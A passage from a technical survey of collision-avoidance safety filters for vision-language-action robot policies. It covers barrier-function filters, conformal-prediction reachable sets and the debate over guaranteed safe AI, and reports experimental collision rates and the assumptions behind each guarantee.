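*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tests a filter on a small robot arm, the SO-101, with the VLA π0.5 as the policy. At the start of each run, a vision-language model names the object to avoid, such as a bottle, and a detector locates it in the camera image. The program uses depth measurements to enclose the object in an ellipsoid and follows its movement by tracking points in the image. Five more ellipsoids enclose the gripper, wrist and forearm. For each of these five, a barrier condition keeps a flat plane between the ellipsoid and the hazard.

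The arm attempted four tasks, such as putting a sugar cube into a cup, four times each with the filter and four times each without. It touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without. It completed the placement in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without. If the filter had no effect, a gap in contacts this large would occur by chance in about 1% of such experiments. However, a person moved the hazard by hand, so conditions may have differed between the two sets of runs.

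The filter ran on a laptop CPU and took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps, while each call to the policy took about 177 milliseconds. The filter receives only the policy's commands, so a larger policy wouldn't slow it down.

Three contacts in 16 runs don't contradict the theory, because the conditions for its guarantee didn't hold. Agarwal lists how the experiment differed from those conditions: the robot holds each command until the next one, the program estimates the hazard's shape and updates its position only every fifth step, and the formula for the motion of the wrist and forearm is approximate. If the filter finds no safe command, the robot executes the network's original one, so the filter gives no protection in the most dangerous situations. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

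In one simulated test, a hazard moved 30 centimetres during the run, and a run counted as a collision if the robot displaced the hazard by more than a millimetre. The collision rate was 46% without the filter and 22% with it. Giving the program the hazard's exact shape and motion lowered the rate only to 18%, so most of the remaining collisions in this test had causes other than perception.

### Covering the whole robot

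Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built a filter that covers the whole arm and whatever it holds. Instead of fitting an ellipsoid to one hazard, they calculate a barrier function for all the free space around the robot by solving Poisson's equation. The solution is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in between. In one dimension, with walls at 0 and 1, the equation h″ = −2 gives

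h(x) = x(1 − x)

which is 0 at both walls and 0.25 halfway between them. In three dimensions, the program solves the equation on a grid and repeats the calculation as obstacles move.

The filter can't check every point on the robot's surface, so it checks a finite set of points and enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between those points. If the enlarged obstacles touch none of the points, the real obstacles can't touch the surface between them. When the gripper picks something up, the program adds points for the held object.

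Wilkinson and colleagues proved that the robot and any object it holds won't collide with anything, provided that the map includes every obstacle and the motors follow the commanded velocities closely enough. In simulation, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. The share of completed tasks rose from 49.1% to 55.5%, partly because some collisions had ended the task. But on tasks with varied target objects, the completion rate fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. The policy sometimes kept reaching for an object that the filter wouldn't let it touch.

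The remaining collisions, in 8.8% of runs, happened even though the simulator supplied noise-free depth measurements. Wilkinson and colleagues give three causes: the cameras never saw some obstacles, some held objects slipped in the gripper, and contact with the simulator's simplified collision shapes, which can extend beyond the visible objects, kept the arm from following its commands. Each cause violates a condition of the proof. The team also ran the filter on a full-size arm, a Franka FR3, while a person and a ball entered its workspace, but they report no success rates for those runs.

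All of these barriers describe geometry, but some requirements, such as not spilling the contents of an open bag, are hard to express geometrically. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter for this task on a real robot, in which the barrier is a trained network that works on another network's predictions. A proof about such a guard would need bounds on both networks, and the guard was meant to avoid the need to bound a network.

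### Reachable sets from repeated runs

Even if no verifier can bound a policy, anyone with a robot or simulator can run it many times. Conformal prediction turns these runs into a statistical guarantee and, like randomised smoothing, needs only the network's outputs.

Suppose a simple model predicts the arm's position at every moment. An engineer runs the robot 999 times, records the largest prediction error in each run, and takes the 990th smallest of these errors, say 4 centimetres. In a new run, the arm stays within 4 centimetres of the prediction throughout with a probability of at least 99%. The region within that distance of the predicted position is a statistical reachable set. If it never overlaps the unsafe region, the run is safe with at least the same probability.

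If the new run resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 990th smallest calibration error only if it takes one of the last ten places, which has a probability of 1%. Lu and colleagues' general rule is to take the k-th smallest of n calibration errors, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the allowed failure probability.

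Since k can't be larger than n, a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 runs, and a guarantee of at most one failure in a million needs 999,999. The size of the network affects only how long each run takes. The 99% is an average over the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have collected. For a particular set of 999, the true probability usually lies between 98.3% and 99.5%.

Recording the largest error in the whole run is important because, if the engineer instead calculated a separate 99% bound for each of 50 time steps, the probability that at least one bound fails could be as high as 50%. The method in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) produces a set for each time step, so the engineer can check the steps one by one, but a guarantee for the whole trajectory still has to cover all the steps together.

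CertVLA uses the same rule to set its tolerance. It computes, for each attack-free run, the smallest tolerance at which every decision would have passed its check, and sets the tolerance to the k-th smallest of these values. This limits how often it rejects an attack-free run. The argument about masks doesn't involve probability, but a larger tolerance lets the executed action differ more from an attack-free one.

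### Conformal prediction for large networks

The verification tool NNV offers conformal prediction alongside its exact and over-approximating methods. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues intend it for problems too large for a deterministic proof (*NNV3*, 2026). *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies probabilistic analysis to semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV's conformal method scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

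The weaker guarantee matters most when the dangerous inputs are rare. If the valve function's inputs are spread evenly between −1,000 and 1,000, only one in 2,000 lands on the ramp, so the set containing only 0 and 1 easily meets a 99% requirement. But that set leaves out every partly open position, and a true output-range bound has to include them all. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the general point that a conformal set contains a new sample with the chosen probability but can be far from the full reachable set. An attacker who can choose the input would choose one whose output falls outside the set.

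The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. The runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new runs is equally likely. Moving a robot to another kitchen breaks this assumption. Yu and colleagues' policy succeeded in 96.8% and 98.6% of runs on two sets of simulated tabletop tasks. When the objects or surroundings changed, its average success rate on tasks from these sets fell to 45.1%, a drop that would not have been visible in calibration runs from before the change.

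Conformal prediction can also supply the error limit that a safety filter needs. If 999 calibration runs give a limit of 2 centimetres on the position error, the filter can keep that much extra distance from obstacles. Its guarantee then holds with 99% probability per run, as long as its other conditions are met. The engineer should collect the calibration runs with the filter on, because the filter changes where the robot goes and therefore what its cameras record.

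### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. Each system would come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the one-dimensional robot, the world model is x' = x + u, the specification is x ≤ 1, and the proof is the argument that a safe state always leads to another safe state.

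Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can obtain the first two for the most serious threats. A proof applies to a mathematical model, which only approximates the physical world. A model for collision avoidance needs little more than the positions and shapes of nearby objects, but proving that a newly designed molecule can't harm anyone would require a far more detailed model of the human body than any that exists.

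Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a guarantee can be useful even if it is probabilistic and holds only relative to a stated model. Ammann also argues that the approach can start with specific, well-understood uses. Manganaris and colleagues similarly expect progress in robotics to come from accepting weaker guarantees in exchange for methods that handle more complex systems, because full certainty about the future is almost never possible outside controlled settings.

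The collision experiments support Dickson's point about world models, since the assumptions behind a correct proof failed in 8.8% of runs even inside a simulator. But the same filter removed almost 90% of the collisions, which supports Ammann's claim that a conditional guarantee can be worth having. The doubt about specifications is harder to answer, because a robot can satisfy every barrier condition in these filters while handing a knife to a small child, and nobody has a formula that would forbid all such actions.

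### Proofs about the guard's code

AI has made one part of the proposal, the verifier, much easier to build, at least for ordinary software. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after first fixing bugs. Such work has taken people years. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

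A safety filter is ordinary software too, so the same approach could prove that its code never crashes and computes the intended formula. This would rule out coding mistakes like the one in Wu and colleagues' stability proof.

These proofs don't make a VLA's attention layers less steep or its output range easier to compute. They also don't guarantee that the filter's inputs are correct. In 6 of Agarwal's 624 simulated runs with the retreating hazard, the vision-language model misnamed the hazard and the filter protected a different object, as it would have even if its code had been fully proved.
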